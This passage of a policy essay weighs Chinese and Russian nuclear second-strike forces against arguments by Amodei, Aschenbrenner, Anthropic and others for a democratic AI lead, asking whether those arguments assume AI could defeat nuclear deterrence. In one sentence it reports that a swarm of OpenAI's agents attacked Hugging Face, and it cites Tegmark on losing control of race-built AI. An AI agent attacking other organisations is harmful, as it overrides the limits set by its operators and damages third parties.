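# Nuclear-armed autocracies and the case for a democratic lead in AI

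## What does a secure second strike prevent?

Several leaders of major AI companies, and a number of writers close to them, argue that democracies should stay ahead of autocracies, mainly China and Russia, in artificial intelligence so that they can deter, contain or constrain them. Both China and Russia have arranged their nuclear weapons so that some would survive an attack and strike back. The effect a technological lead could have on either state depends first on what its nuclear weapons already prevent. Strategists studied that question throughout the Cold War and developed a fairly precise vocabulary for it.

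Second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. Britain, for example, has four nuclear-powered submarines that carry nuclear ballistic missiles and survive by staying hidden, and it keeps at least one of them on patrol at all times. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimate that the submarine on patrol carries about 40 warheads. Even if an enemy destroyed every base and ministry in Britain, that submarine could still retaliate, so an enemy who knows this has little reason to attack.

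When two states both have a second-strike capability, neither can attack first and survive. Strategists call this mutual assured destruction, and the United States and Russia are the standard example. Kristensen and Korda estimate that in January 2026 the United States had about 1,770 warheads on missiles or at bases with operational forces, and Russia about 1,796. Russia keeps its silo and submarine missiles ready to launch within minutes, according to *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). A government can be in a state of mutual assured destruction without having chosen it or liking it.

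A government that dislikes being vulnerable to retaliation may plan for a counterforce strike, an attack on the opponent's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. For example, the United States could attack the 120 missile silos that China has built near Yumen, in Gansu province. The strongest version is a disarming, or "splendid", first strike, which leaves the opponent unable to retaliate effectively. Nobody has ever carried one out. Until its recent building programme, China had 18 silos for the DF-5, an old liquid-fuelled missile that can reach the United States. If those had been its only long-range weapons, an attacker who knew where all 18 were could have aimed two accurate warheads at each and, with some luck, left China with none to retaliate with.

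Deterrence means using a threat to keep an opponent from doing something. For example, Kristensen and colleagues judge that Russia issues nuclear warnings during its war in Ukraine mainly to keep the United States and NATO from intervening militarily. Compellence means using a threat to make an opponent do something, or stop something it is already doing. In October 1962, the United States demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba, and backed the demand with a naval blockade and the prospect of an attack. A second strike serves deterrence well because the threat is simple and the opponent can comply by doing nothing. Historians and political scientists dispute how far nuclear weapons also help with compellence.

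### Why hiding matters more than numbers

A silo's position is fixed. Analysts using commercial satellite images found China's new silo fields while they were still being built, and a military opponent can do at least as well. Adding warheads to a missile in a known silo does nothing to protect it and makes it a better target. Russia has about 40 ageing SS-18 missiles in silos, which together can carry up to 400 warheads. An attacker using two warheads per silo could destroy up to 400 warheads with 80. Kristensen and Korda write that a single missile with several independently aimed warheads can destroy the missiles in as many as ten silos.

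A Russian Borei-class submarine carries 16 missiles with four to six warheads each, or 64 to 96 in all, far fewer than the SS-18s can carry. An attacker that doesn't know where the submarine is cannot destroy it, even with ten thousand warheads. Mobile launchers, which are trucks or similar vehicles that carry and fire ballistic missiles, survive on land in the same way, by moving and hiding.

An attacker could have a high chance of destroying any one mobile launcher and still be unlikely to destroy them all. China has about 132 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles. Suppose an attacker had a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, and that success against one did not affect the chance of success against another. The chance of destroying all 132 would be about one in a thousand (0.95^132), and on average six or seven launchers would survive. At 99 percent per launcher, the chance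 of destroying them all would be about 27 percent, and at 99.9 percent it would be about 88 percent. The per-launcher percentages are illustrative assumptions, not estimates of any country's real ability to find mobile launchers.

The weak spot in this reasoning is the assumption that each launcher's chance of being found is independent of the others'. An opponent who could read the messages that tell every launcher where to go could find all 132 at once. The case for worrying about new technology rests largely on such possibilities, though whether AI could find the hidden forces is disputed.

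Hiding also protects submarines only while they are at sea. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, found all six Chinese missile submarines in port on satellite images from 8 March 2026, four at their base on Hainan Island and two at a shipyard. The boats are noisy by American and Russian standards, and the same analysts expect China to keep them in protected waters during a war, in either the South China Sea or the Bohai Sea. Their missiles cannot reach the continental United States from the South China Sea.

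Bombers parked on a runway are more vulnerable. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, sent drones against five Russian air bases and destroyed seven Tu-95 bombers, a type that carries nuclear cruise missiles. Russia has since moved most of its remaining Tu-95s to a base in the Far East and scattered its Tu-160s.

### Three ways to defeat a second strike

A state that wants to escape retaliation can destroy the opponent's weapons before launch, block the launch order, or intercept the missiles in flight. The three combine in a simple way. If a state has N warheads on its missiles, the number that arrive is roughly

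N × s × c × p

where s is the share that survives the attack, c is the share that receives a valid launch order, and p is the share that gets through the defences. Take the 409 or so warheads that China has for its intercontinental missiles, and suppose that it has mounted all of them. If the attacker destroys nine in ten, every surviving unit gets its order, and the defences stop half of what is left, about 20 warheads arrive. Most of them would have a yield of about 425 kilotons, some 28 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. No formula fixes how much damage counts as unacceptable. That depends on what the attacker hoped to gain, but few governments would trade 20 cities for anything.

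China relies on geography as well as movement to protect its missiles from destruction on the ground. It disperses launchers in tunnels across large mountainous areas, and Kristensen and colleagues think that even a large nuclear power could not stop China from retaliating with at least some of its missiles. This is their judgement rather than the result of a model, and "some" may be fewer than Beijing wants. The Pentagon believes that China is therefore also preparing for launch on warning, which means firing its missiles after detecting an attack but before it lands. Kristensen and Korda report the Pentagon's assessment that Chinese satellites can detect an incoming intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of its launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes.

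Launch on warning lets a country use silo-based missiles that an attack would otherwise destroy, but it gives a leader less time to discover that the alarm is false. It also weakens crisis stability, the condition in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis, because a leader who fears losing the missiles has a reason to fire early.

The launch order passes through nuclear command and control, which consists of the sensors, communications, people and procedures used to order and carry out a launch. Analysts believe that only three people in Russia hold the briefcases that can authorise nuclear use: the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff. An order from the president needs the signature of one of the other two. Russia also keeps a regiment of missiles without warheads at Yurya in case ordinary communications fail. Kristensen and colleagues believe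 that these missiles serve as a backup transmitter of launch codes.

A launch order would take longer to carry out in China, because the warheads must first be moved. The Central Military Commission, the top military body of party and state, controls them and keeps most of them in storage, some at regional sites and some at a central depot in the Qinling mountains. Before a launch, special units would have to hand over the warheads and crews would have to mount them on missiles. Kristensen and colleagues do not regard this as a serious weakness, because a nuclear attack would probably follow weeks of rising tension or a conventional war, and China would use that time to arm its missiles. This argument is persuasive for an attack that grows out of a crisis, but less so for a surprise attack, and a disarming first strike works best as a surprise.

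Moscow has worried longest about interception. Its leaders believe that American missile defences will one day endanger Russia's ability to retaliate, and Kristensen and colleagues count this among the motives for its modernisation programme. Russia already has countermeasures in service. The SS-18 missile has room for 14 objects on its upper stage, of which up to ten are warheads and the rest are thought to be decoys. A dozen other missiles carry the Avangard, a glide vehicle that manoeuvres on its way down. In July 2021 China tested a weapon that flew about 40,000 kilometres around the world and came down close to its target. Such a weapon could approach from a direction the defender does not expect, though the United States does not design its present missile defences to stop a Chinese attack. Whether AI could make blocking launch orders or intercepting missiles more likely to succeed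 is as contested as its use in finding submarines.

### Chinese and Russian forces in 2026

Neither China nor Russia publishes a full account of its arsenal. The best public figures come from the Nuclear Notebook, a series that researchers at the Federation of American Scientists write for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Two of those researchers also write the SIPRI chapter, so the two sets of figures are not independent. The silo and mobile-launcher counts below are totals across the missile types listed in the *Bulletin*'s *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* and *Russian nuclear forces, 2026*.

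| | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads in the military stockpile | about 620 | about 4,400 |
| Of these, deployed | perhaps 34 | about 1,796 |
| Silos for intercontinental missiles | 343, many still empty | 126 |
| Mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles | 132 | 198 |
| Missile submarines | 6, with 72 missiles | 13, with 208 missiles |
| Nuclear-capable heavy bombers | about 20 | about 60 |
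| Treaty limits | none; never a party to New START | none since February 2026; Moscow says it will keep to the old limits if Washington does |

China also has about 300 mobile launchers for the DF-26, an intermediate-range missile that can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead. Perhaps a third of the launchers have a nuclear role. The missile can reach Guam, India and much of Russia, but not the American mainland.

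The size of China's stockpile is uncertain. The Pentagon's latest annual report put it in the low 600s and kept the forecast of more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Kristensen and colleagues can reproduce the Pentagon's current figure only by assigning up to 160 warheads to China's new silos. The Pentagon says China has loaded more than 100 of those silos, but a search of commercial satellite images found no widespread loading. American forecasts have also been badly wrong before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency expected that China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but in 2020 the Pentagon's count was only in the low 200s. The current expansion is real, since the silos are visible in satellite images, but how far it will go is a guess. To get far beyond 1,000 warheads, China would need to produce more fissile material.

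Estimates for Russia differ less. US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, gave a figure of about 4,600 warheads in March 2026, against the Notebook's 4,400. The web page *Current status* gives an estimate of about 1,530 warheads on 575 deployed strategic launchers in January 2026. The 310 land-based missiles it lists by type include no SS-18s, whereas the Notebook includes 40. The Notebook also counts some 200 weapons stored at bomber bases as deployed.

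Outsiders could once check such estimates against official data. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed strategic missiles and bombers, and to 800 launchers in total, deployed or not (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It also required them to exchange data. Russia last did so for September 2022, when it declared 1,549 warheads, and it suspended its participation the following year. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for a year after the treaty ran out. The treaty expired in February 2026, and the US government rejected the offer, calling the agreement a "bad deal".

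Russia could now in theory raise its deployed arsenal by up to 60 percent by loading stored warheads onto its existing missiles and bombers. Kristensen and colleagues estimate this would take hours or days for the bombers, months for the submarines and several years for the land-based missiles.

Russia and China pose different problems for a country seeking an advantage through AI. Russia is the nuclear equal of the United States, with a stockpile somewhat larger than the American 3,700 warheads. It has little frontier AI, so the American lead there is already wide, but Russia has spent decades preparing its arsenal to face the United States. China is the closest rival in AI and has about a sixth as many warheads as the United States. The Pentagon once projected that China would have 1,500 warheads by 2035, though it has since stopped repeating that figure. Even that many would be less than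 half the American stockpile. Yet China already has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than Russia or the United States. A disarming strike against China, if one is conceivable at all, would have been easier ten years ago than it is now, and will probably be harder still in 2030.

### What the threat of retaliation covers

A secure second strike protects a government's vital interests, meaning what it would risk nuclear war to keep, above all its own survival. An invasion aimed at Moscow or Beijing, a nuclear attack on either country, or an attempt to overthrow its government by force would clearly threaten those interests. Retaliating would restore nothing that the attacker had destroyed and would probably bring a further attack, so the threat to retaliate is most believable when the government making it has little left to lose.

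Russia has tried to widen the range of attacks that its nuclear threats deter. Its 2020 doctrine allowed nuclear use against a conventional attack when the existence of the state was in jeopardy. The 2024 version instead covers conventional aggression that creates a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. It also lists attacks on important state or military infrastructure that would disrupt Russia's nuclear response. Kristensen and colleagues think the new wording could be read as a lower threshold, but they cannot tell whether the military has changed its actual plans.

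The Ukrainian raid of June 2025 hit bombers in Russia's nuclear force, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. A month earlier, India used conventional weapons to strike Pakistani air and missile bases, including some that analysts believe have nuclear missions, even though Pakistan has about 170 warheads. According to Kristensen and Korda, both governments took deliberate steps to keep the fighting conventional, though they consider the risk of sudden escalation there serious. Nuclear weapons did not prevent limited attacks in either case. Such cases may make deterrence seem to fail more often than it does, because the attacks it prevents cannot be observed.

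A secure second strike gives even less protection to interests that are distant or less important, such as a client government abroad, a disputed reef, or a share of a foreign market. An opponent can press on these without threatening the survival of the government defending them, and a threat of nuclear war over them would be hard to believe.

Taiwan falls somewhere in between, and the distinction matters most for China there. Beijing's declared policy is never to use nuclear weapons first, but Chinese officials have said in private that they reserve the right to do so if an enemy attacks their nuclear forces with conventional weapons. The Pentagon thinks China would probably also consider first use if a conventional defeat over Taiwan gravely threatened the survival of Communist Party rule. If so, Chinese leaders may not consider the island itself worth a nuclear war, but they might risk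 one to avoid the political consequences of losing it. An opponent cannot tell in advance at what point the leadership would see a defeat abroad as a threat to its own rule.

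## What is a democratic lead in AI supposed to do to China and Russia?

The best-known argument for a democratic lead comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He made it in October 2024 in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about the good AI could do, and has returned to it in three essays since January 2026. The essays concern what he calls powerful AI, meaning systems that outperform Nobel laureates in most fields and run in millions of copies, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that powerful AI might be only one or two years away but could take considerably longer.

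In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*. It is about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In July, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued in the *Washington Post* for an American-led coalition of like-minded countries.

All three want democracies to have an AI lead, the margin in time or capability by which one state's most advanced AI exceeds another's. They want it for several purposes, which form a ladder according to how much China or Russia would have to give up:

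1. Defend against AI-enabled attack, such as an automated attack on a power grid.
2. Deter an invasion, for example of Taiwan.
3. Contain the autocracy, so that it cannot extend its power abroad.
4. Limit what its government can do to its own citizens with AI.
5. Make the government accept the coalition's terms, such as giving up the race for the most advanced AI.
6. Dominate it militarily, so that it would lose any war it fought.

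None of the authors sets the aims out in this order, and they often move from one to another within a paragraph.

### Defence and deterrence

Amodei's case for defence begins with a world in which only one country's military has powerful AI. Other countries would be "outsmarted at every turn", he writes, as in a war between humans and mice. He worries about swarms of autonomous drones, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda, and AI advice on strategy. In his view, a country could use its own drones against an attacker's and improve its cyberdefences only if it had comparably powerful AI.

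This argument shows only that democracies need parity. Amodei has two reasons for wanting a lead. First, each generation of AI can help build the next, so a small lead might grow until nobody could catch up, and he doesn't want an authoritarian state to gain that lead. Second, he wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that if the United States and China had equally good AI, China could probably put more talent and money into military uses and draw on its large industrial base.

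The best evidence for the defensive aim comes from cybersecurity. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that the developers of the Firefox browser used Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack. In one month, they fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs as their monthly average in 2025. The paper argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. The bug count covers one browser and comes from the company that makes the model, but it is a measurement, while most of the claims for more ambitious aims rest on argument alone.

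The texts contain very little about deterring an invasion. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, America's "overwhelming AI advantage is a powerful deterrent to aggression", but Anthropic does not name the aggressor or explain how the advantage deters it. The most likely mechanism is that an attacker expects to fail. If Taiwan had thousands of drones that could find and sink landing ships without a human pilot, Beijing might decide not to send the ships. Amodei comes close to this argument when he writes that drones have been key to defending Ukraine and would probably be key to defending Taiwan.

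In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) attacks most of Amodei's reasoning about China but agrees that democracies should keep enough technological, economic and military strength to deter aggression.

### Containment and repression

Amodei argues that a coalition of the United States and its democratic allies with "predominance in powerful AI" could defend itself, and could also contain autocracies and "limit their AI totalitarian abuses". The two aims would affect Beijing very differently.

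In Amodei's later writing, containment is largely economic. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes a coalition whose members share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to everyone else, so that joining becomes more and more attractive compared with staying outside. Ideally every country would join. If some do not, the coalition would still put democracies in the best position to "contain and outcompete" the regimes that stay committed to repression. Anthropic's scenario describes a commercial form of containment, in which Chinese AI companies can win customers only in a small group of autocracies.

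China's government could survive this kind of containment, at least for a time. The Soviet Union survived American containment for more than forty years, and Chinese leaders have studied its collapse. *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's most recent essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, according to KNBA's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

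Amodei also wants to limit repression inside autocracies, because a balance of power would not help the people who live under them. Several powers with powerful AI might be unable to defeat one another but able to repress their own populations indefinitely, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. At present a dictator needs people to carry out his orders, and some of them will refuse. AI could remove that limit. Limiting repression might therefore require a democratic lead even if parity were enough for defence.

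Dario Amodei suggests that democracies could use their intelligence services "to disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He also suggests they could build an international taboo against mass surveillance and mass propaganda with powerful AI, and treat some of these uses as crimes against humanity. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he had imagined information channels that autocracies would be technically unable to block. Anthropic adds that models with democratic values would make it harder for authoritarian states to violate rights. That would only work on a government that depended on those models. China's surveillance system in Xinjiang did not depend on the most advanced American models, and China could keep running it with models several years behind them.

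Amodei also raises, without endorsing it, the stronger view that autocracy is no longer an acceptable form of government once powerful AI exists. The Chinese government would still see this view as a threat to its survival, the interest its nuclear weapons most clearly protect.

### Terms and domination

The fullest plan for getting an autocracy to accept terms is the "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies first secures its chip supply, builds AI quickly and delays its adversaries by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment. It then uses its advantage to gain military superiority, the stick, while offering a share in the benefits of AI, the carrot, to more and more countries in return for their support. Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered civilian nuclear technology to other countries. The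 worst adversaries become isolated, and eventually they are better off giving up the competition and taking the benefits than facing a stronger opponent. Amodei hopes the result might be an "eternal 1991".

This is compellence, since China would have to stop something it is already doing. Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, writes that the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, also uses the term "entente", while others privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China". He calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, mainly because nobody yet knows how to control the AI this race would produce, so the winner might lose control of it.

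Aschenbrenner proposes a similar bargain, but without demands about China's domestic politics. He argues that once the United States is clearly going to win, it should offer China a deal. China would accept common safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence, and in return would get the peaceful benefits and a guarantee that nobody would interfere in its internal affairs. The Chinese government would find this easier to accept than a demand about how it governs. The harm would fall on people in China, whom Amodei considers the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression.

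Anthropic calls the lead a "fundamental prerequisite" for getting favourable terms from authoritarian states. In its good scenario, the United States gains leverage over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. The paper does not list these terms, so it is unclear whether Anthropic means a safety agreement or something much larger.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) now makes the more modest proposal that companies slow down so that safety work can catch up. He published the essay in September, after a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Independent evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democracies would agree on limits, and governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei also wants the United States to keep its lead, and KNBA reports his warning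 that America and other countries would be in "grave danger" if China moved ahead. In the same article, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asks what cooperation on safety would look like to Beijing while Washington restricts its access to advanced chips.

Anthropic argues that talks with China go best when the American lead is large. Cold War history gives this limited support. When Washington and Moscow signed the first agreement of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in 1972, the Soviet Union had already overtaken the United States in land-based intercontinental missiles. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to the *Straits Times*, Falcucci notes that Amodei mentions those talks, and argues that their lesson lies in both sides recognising that they were vulnerable. One case does not settle the question, and a weaker China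 might also negotiate because it had no better choice.

None of these writers proposes to attack or conquer China or Russia. They treat military domination as a capability that makes the other aims possible. Amodei writes that at some level the only response to autocratic threats is to "match and outclass them militarily". But the Chinese and Russian governments have to plan for what the coalition could do as well as what it says it wants.

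| Text | Highest political aim | Part played by military superiority |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) | Make China accept terms, without touching its domestic rule | Decisive; the reason China would negotiate |
| Altman's op-ed (July 2024) | Contain: keep authoritarian states from shaping AI worldwide | Small; the stress is on chips, cybersecurity and common rules |
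| Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) | Make adversaries give up the competition | The "stick" |
| Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) | Limit repression inside autocracies | Needed to answer autocratic threats |
| Anthropic, *2028* (May 2026) | Obtain favourable terms from Beijing | Deters aggression |
| Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) | Contain, while admitting states that reject AI repression | Very large after a lead of about three years |
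| Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) | Agree on limits with China, if compliance can be verified | Mainly a reason not to let China lead |

Other company leaders have argued for a democratic lead without saying much about what it is for. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote with a colleague in February 2025 that democracies should lead in AI development, as Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. Alexandr Wang, then at the data company Scale AI and now in charge of AI at Meta, bought a newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling Donald Trump that America must win the AI war. Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, told a House committee that AI systems reflect the societies that build them. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued in 2024 that America's strength lay in open development, and he doubted that keeping models closed would keep them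 from China.

These companies also benefit from the argument. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how the industry has used competition with China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Not all of them want lighter regulation, though. Amodei asks for binding rules along with export controls, which fits poorly with the idea that he invokes China simply to avoid regulation.

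### Chips, armies and benefits

The main instrument is denying China and Russia the chips that advanced AI needs. Training and running these systems takes a lot of processing power, and companies in the United States and allied countries make the best chips and the machines that produce them. Tarun Chhabra (2025), also of Anthropic, told the Senate that access to these chips and tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

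In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that the best American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. It believes the United States and its allies could extend this lead to 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they acted now, though that figure is a guess about what policy could achieve. With that lead, if an American company released a model with a major new capability in 2028, China would have nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. The paper cites a projection that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

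Chinese companies get round American export controls in two main ways. They obtain American chips through smuggling or by renting data centres abroad, and they copy the abilities of American models by collecting their outputs in bulk, a practice called distillation. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, with diverting servers worth 2.5 billion dollars to China. The House of Representatives passed a bill on the foreign data centres in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not passed it by May. China's Commerce Ministry calls the American accusations about distillation groundless and says that many AI companies use the technique.

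Amodei does not expect chip denial to delay China by more than a few years, because China will eventually build its own chips. Democracies would have to use their lead to deter or press Beijing in that time, unless self-improving AI made the lead permanent. He also wants to "spend" part of the lead on building AI more carefully. If democracies held a 12-month lead and used six months of it for safety work, only six would remain for deterring or pressing Beijing. In *AI slow down*, Kumari (2026) describes this as the central tension in Amodei's position.

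Democratic armies and intelligence agencies would turn the lead into power, which is why Anthropic supplies them with AI. Amodei would let them use it for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He rules out domestic mass surveillance and propaganda. He also wants strong oversight of autonomous weapons, because a handful of people might otherwise command a drone army on their own.

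Shared benefits are supposed to hold the coalition together. Members would share chips, AI-driven intelligence and cyberdefences, and might approve new medicines under common rules so that AI-designed drugs could reach patients in every member country sooner. They would have to reject AI-powered repression but would keep full authority over their own affairs. Altman's 2024 version also centred on shared infrastructure, cybersecurity and export rules, and included new international bodies to set norms. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that the most dangerous systems threaten people everywhere, and that a body with wider legitimacy than any coalition should certify these systems and restrict them where necessary.

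### Which autocracies?

China is the main target. Amodei puts the Chinese Communist Party first in his list of actors who might use AI to seize power, because China combines advanced AI, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies with advanced AI come second, then undemocratic countries with large data centres, then AI companies. He does not name Russia in the list. Anthropic's paper also concentrates on the Chinese Communist Party.

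These texts mention Russia mostly as the invader of Ukraine. Amodei cites the war as a demonstration of drone warfare, and Ukraine as the obvious example of a democracy that needs help. Altman quotes Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. None of the texts contains a separate strategy for Russia, although its nuclear arsenal is far larger than China's.

Denying Russia chips does little because it has so little frontier AI to slow down. The coalition's current wide lead has not stopped Russia from fighting in Ukraine, which shows that a lead in models does not automatically affect a war. This is weak evidence against the case for a lead in powerful AI, because today's systems are far less capable and Ukraine's allies have limited their help for other reasons.

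### From a lead in AI to military superiority

Nearly all of the more ambitious aims depend on the claim that an AI lead brings military superiority. Amodei explains this by imagining 100 million geniuses, of whom ten million could work on military strategy, ten million on weapons research, ten million on making drones, and so on. A nation without powerful AI, or even one three years behind, could then be like medieval swordsmen facing American Marines of the Second World War.

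Aschenbrenner expects a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to be as decisive as the American-led coalition's lead in military technology over Iraq in 1991, which he puts at 20 to 30 years. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and had had time to dig in, but the coalition defeated it in a ground war of 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He expects a much shorter lead to be enough with superintelligence because it would speed up military research enormously. If it made research ten times faster, for instance, a two-year lead would equal about 20 years of research at today's pace.

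The doubtful step is from research to military strength. The coalition in 1991 had spent years building its stealth aircraft, guided bombs and tanks and training people to use them. A better missile design has no military effect until a factory has produced the missile in quantity. Anthropic writes that a regime could field a new AI capability in weeks. That is plausible for finding software vulnerabilities, but much less so for anything that needs a new ship or aircraft. Amodei himself, in defining powerful AI, allows that the physical world may limit its speed. Bauschard asks why model capabilities should outweigh manufacturing, energy, minerals and logistics, in several of which China is strong. Amodei would reply that AI geniuses can also design robots and run factories, but how fast they could do so is a guess.

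Anthropic's unfavourable scenario adds to the doubt. In it, China's models are slightly worse than America's, but the balance of power still shifts towards China because China deploys its models faster.

The coalition's victory in the Gulf War may also owe less to technology than Aschenbrenner thinks. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Victory Misplaced* (1996) that Iraqi mistakes made the coalition's technology far more deadly than it would have been against a skilled opponent. Iraqi crews, for example, piled sand in front of their tanks, which revealed the tanks' positions and did not stop the coalition's shells. China's army has had more than thirty years to study that war. The coalition also stopped after freeing Kuwait and left Saddam Hussein in power. Iraq, unlike China and Russia, had no nuclear weapons.

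## Do the essays assume that AI can cancel nuclear deterrence?

Aschenbrenner openly assumes that AI can cancel nuclear deterrence. In *Situational Awareness*, he writes that the advantage from superintelligence "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents". He thinks it would probably let the leading country carry out a disarming first strike, destroying an adversary's nuclear forces before the adversary could use them. In his view, the leader could also wipe out a rival's military power "without taking significant casualties".

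Amodei also discusses nuclear deterrence, but as a protection for democracies that might fail. The other writing on a democratic lead tends not to discuss it, so whether that writing assumes AI can defeat a rival's nuclear forces depends on what its aims would require.

### Aschenbrenner's claim

Aschenbrenner describes ways to destroy the weapons, block the launch order and intercept the missiles. Better sensors and analysis would locate mobile launchers and even the quietest submarines. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would get behind enemy lines, find the nuclear forces, and sabotage and "decapitate" them. In nuclear strategy, decapitation usually means killing the people who can order a launch or cutting them off from their forces. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. He adds that science might produce something new, such as a way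 to switch off every nuclear weapon remotely.

Aschenbrenner's only measured evidence on missile defence comes from Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel, the United States and their allies reportedly intercepted 99 percent of about 300 missiles. At that rate, about three missiles would still get through. That is a minor failure if they carry conventional warheads, but nuclear warheads could destroy three cities. The rest of his case is a forecast of what a billion automated scientists would invent, and he concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction might slow them down.

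In a footnote, he credits the arms control agreements of the 1980s with leaving the United States and the Soviet Union thousands of weapons each, so that mutual assured destruction would have survived even if one side had begun a crash programme to build more. He thinks superintelligence would end that stability, because new weapons and missile defences would repeatedly upset deterrence. A lead of a couple of years would then mean "complete dominance", and he finds it plausible that a few months would be enough.

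### Amodei's doubt

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei fears that an autocracy with the best AI could conquer other countries. He considers the objection that a country facing an army of autonomous weapons could threaten a nuclear response, but he is "not totally sure" this would deter an opponent with powerful AI. Such AI, he writes, might find ways to detect and strike nuclear submarines, run influence operations against the people who operate nuclear weapons infrastructure, or carry out a cyberattack on the satellites that detect launches.

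Finding the submarines would reduce the share of weapons that survive an attack, and manipulating the operators would reduce the share whose crews receive and obey a launch order. Blinding the satellites would matter mainly to a country that relies on launch on warning. Britain has no missile silos, and blinding every warning satellite would not reveal where its submarine on patrol was. American silo-based missiles would be more exposed, because their crews might not learn of an attack until it landed.

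Amodei also imagines a takeover that leaves the nuclear weapons untouched. Surveillance and propaganda alone might be enough to control a country, with no clear moment when its leaders could see what was happening and decide that a nuclear response was appropriate. He allows that none of this may be feasible and that the deterrent may still work, but he thinks the stakes are too high to take the risk.

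In footnote 33 he writes that this is also a reason to make nuclear deterrents more secure, and that nuclear-armed democracies should do so. But he says nobody knows what powerful AI will be able to do or which defences will work against it, so democracies shouldn't assume that these measures will solve the problem. He doesn't give similar advice about Chinese or Russian forces, or propose that democracies attack them. Throughout the passage, the attacker is an autocracy and a democracy is trying to keep its deterrent.

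Amodei makes a stronger claim in his later essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Bauschard quotes him as writing that if Chinese projects gained the lead and kept control of their AI, they would "be in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Falcucci quotes him as calling China "militarily existential". But the United States, Britain, France and India have nuclear weapons, so China could dominate these democracies militarily only if their deterrents failed, or if domination stopped short of anything they would use nuclear weapons to prevent.

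If a Chinese lead could overcome American nuclear forces, an American lead could presumably overcome China's smaller ones. That reading would commit Amodei to something close to Aschenbrenner's claim. But he may have meant democracies without nuclear weapons, such as Taiwan. A single sentence about drones is weak evidence that he has given up the caution he showed in January.

### Where nuclear weapons appear only as a comparison

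In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published five months after *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei mentions nuclear weapons only to explain how important AI is. He writes that AI will reshape policy as nuclear weapons reshaped geopolitics, and that future strategy must form around AI as it did around nuclear weapons, "but potentially even more so". He also warns that the most powerful systems may one day resemble weaponisable nuclear material and need stricter regulation than aircraft do. He doesn't discuss the arsenals of China or Russia.

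The omission affects his comparison between a nation with powerful AI and Marines fighting medieval swordsmen. The swordsmen could not strike the Marines' home country, whereas China and Russia can strike American cities. The essay also lists what the democratic coalition should provide for its mutual defence, including cyberdefences, drones, manufacturing and shared intelligence. The list leaves out protecting the members' nuclear deterrents, which he had recommended in January.

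Anthropic expects advanced AI to "shape the future military balance". The examples in the section of *2028* on military uses are autonomous targeting, finding software vulnerabilities and coordinating drone swarms. The section does not mention nuclear forces, although it concerns the balance between two countries that have hundreds or thousands of warheads.

An author may leave out nuclear weapons because he believes AI will defeat them, because he believes his aims would never provoke their use, or because his subject is chips and regulation. The omission alone does not show which reason applies.

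### Where the argument conflicts with a second strike

The more ambitious aims rest on two claims about an AI lead. The state of the Chinese and Russian arsenals adds two more:

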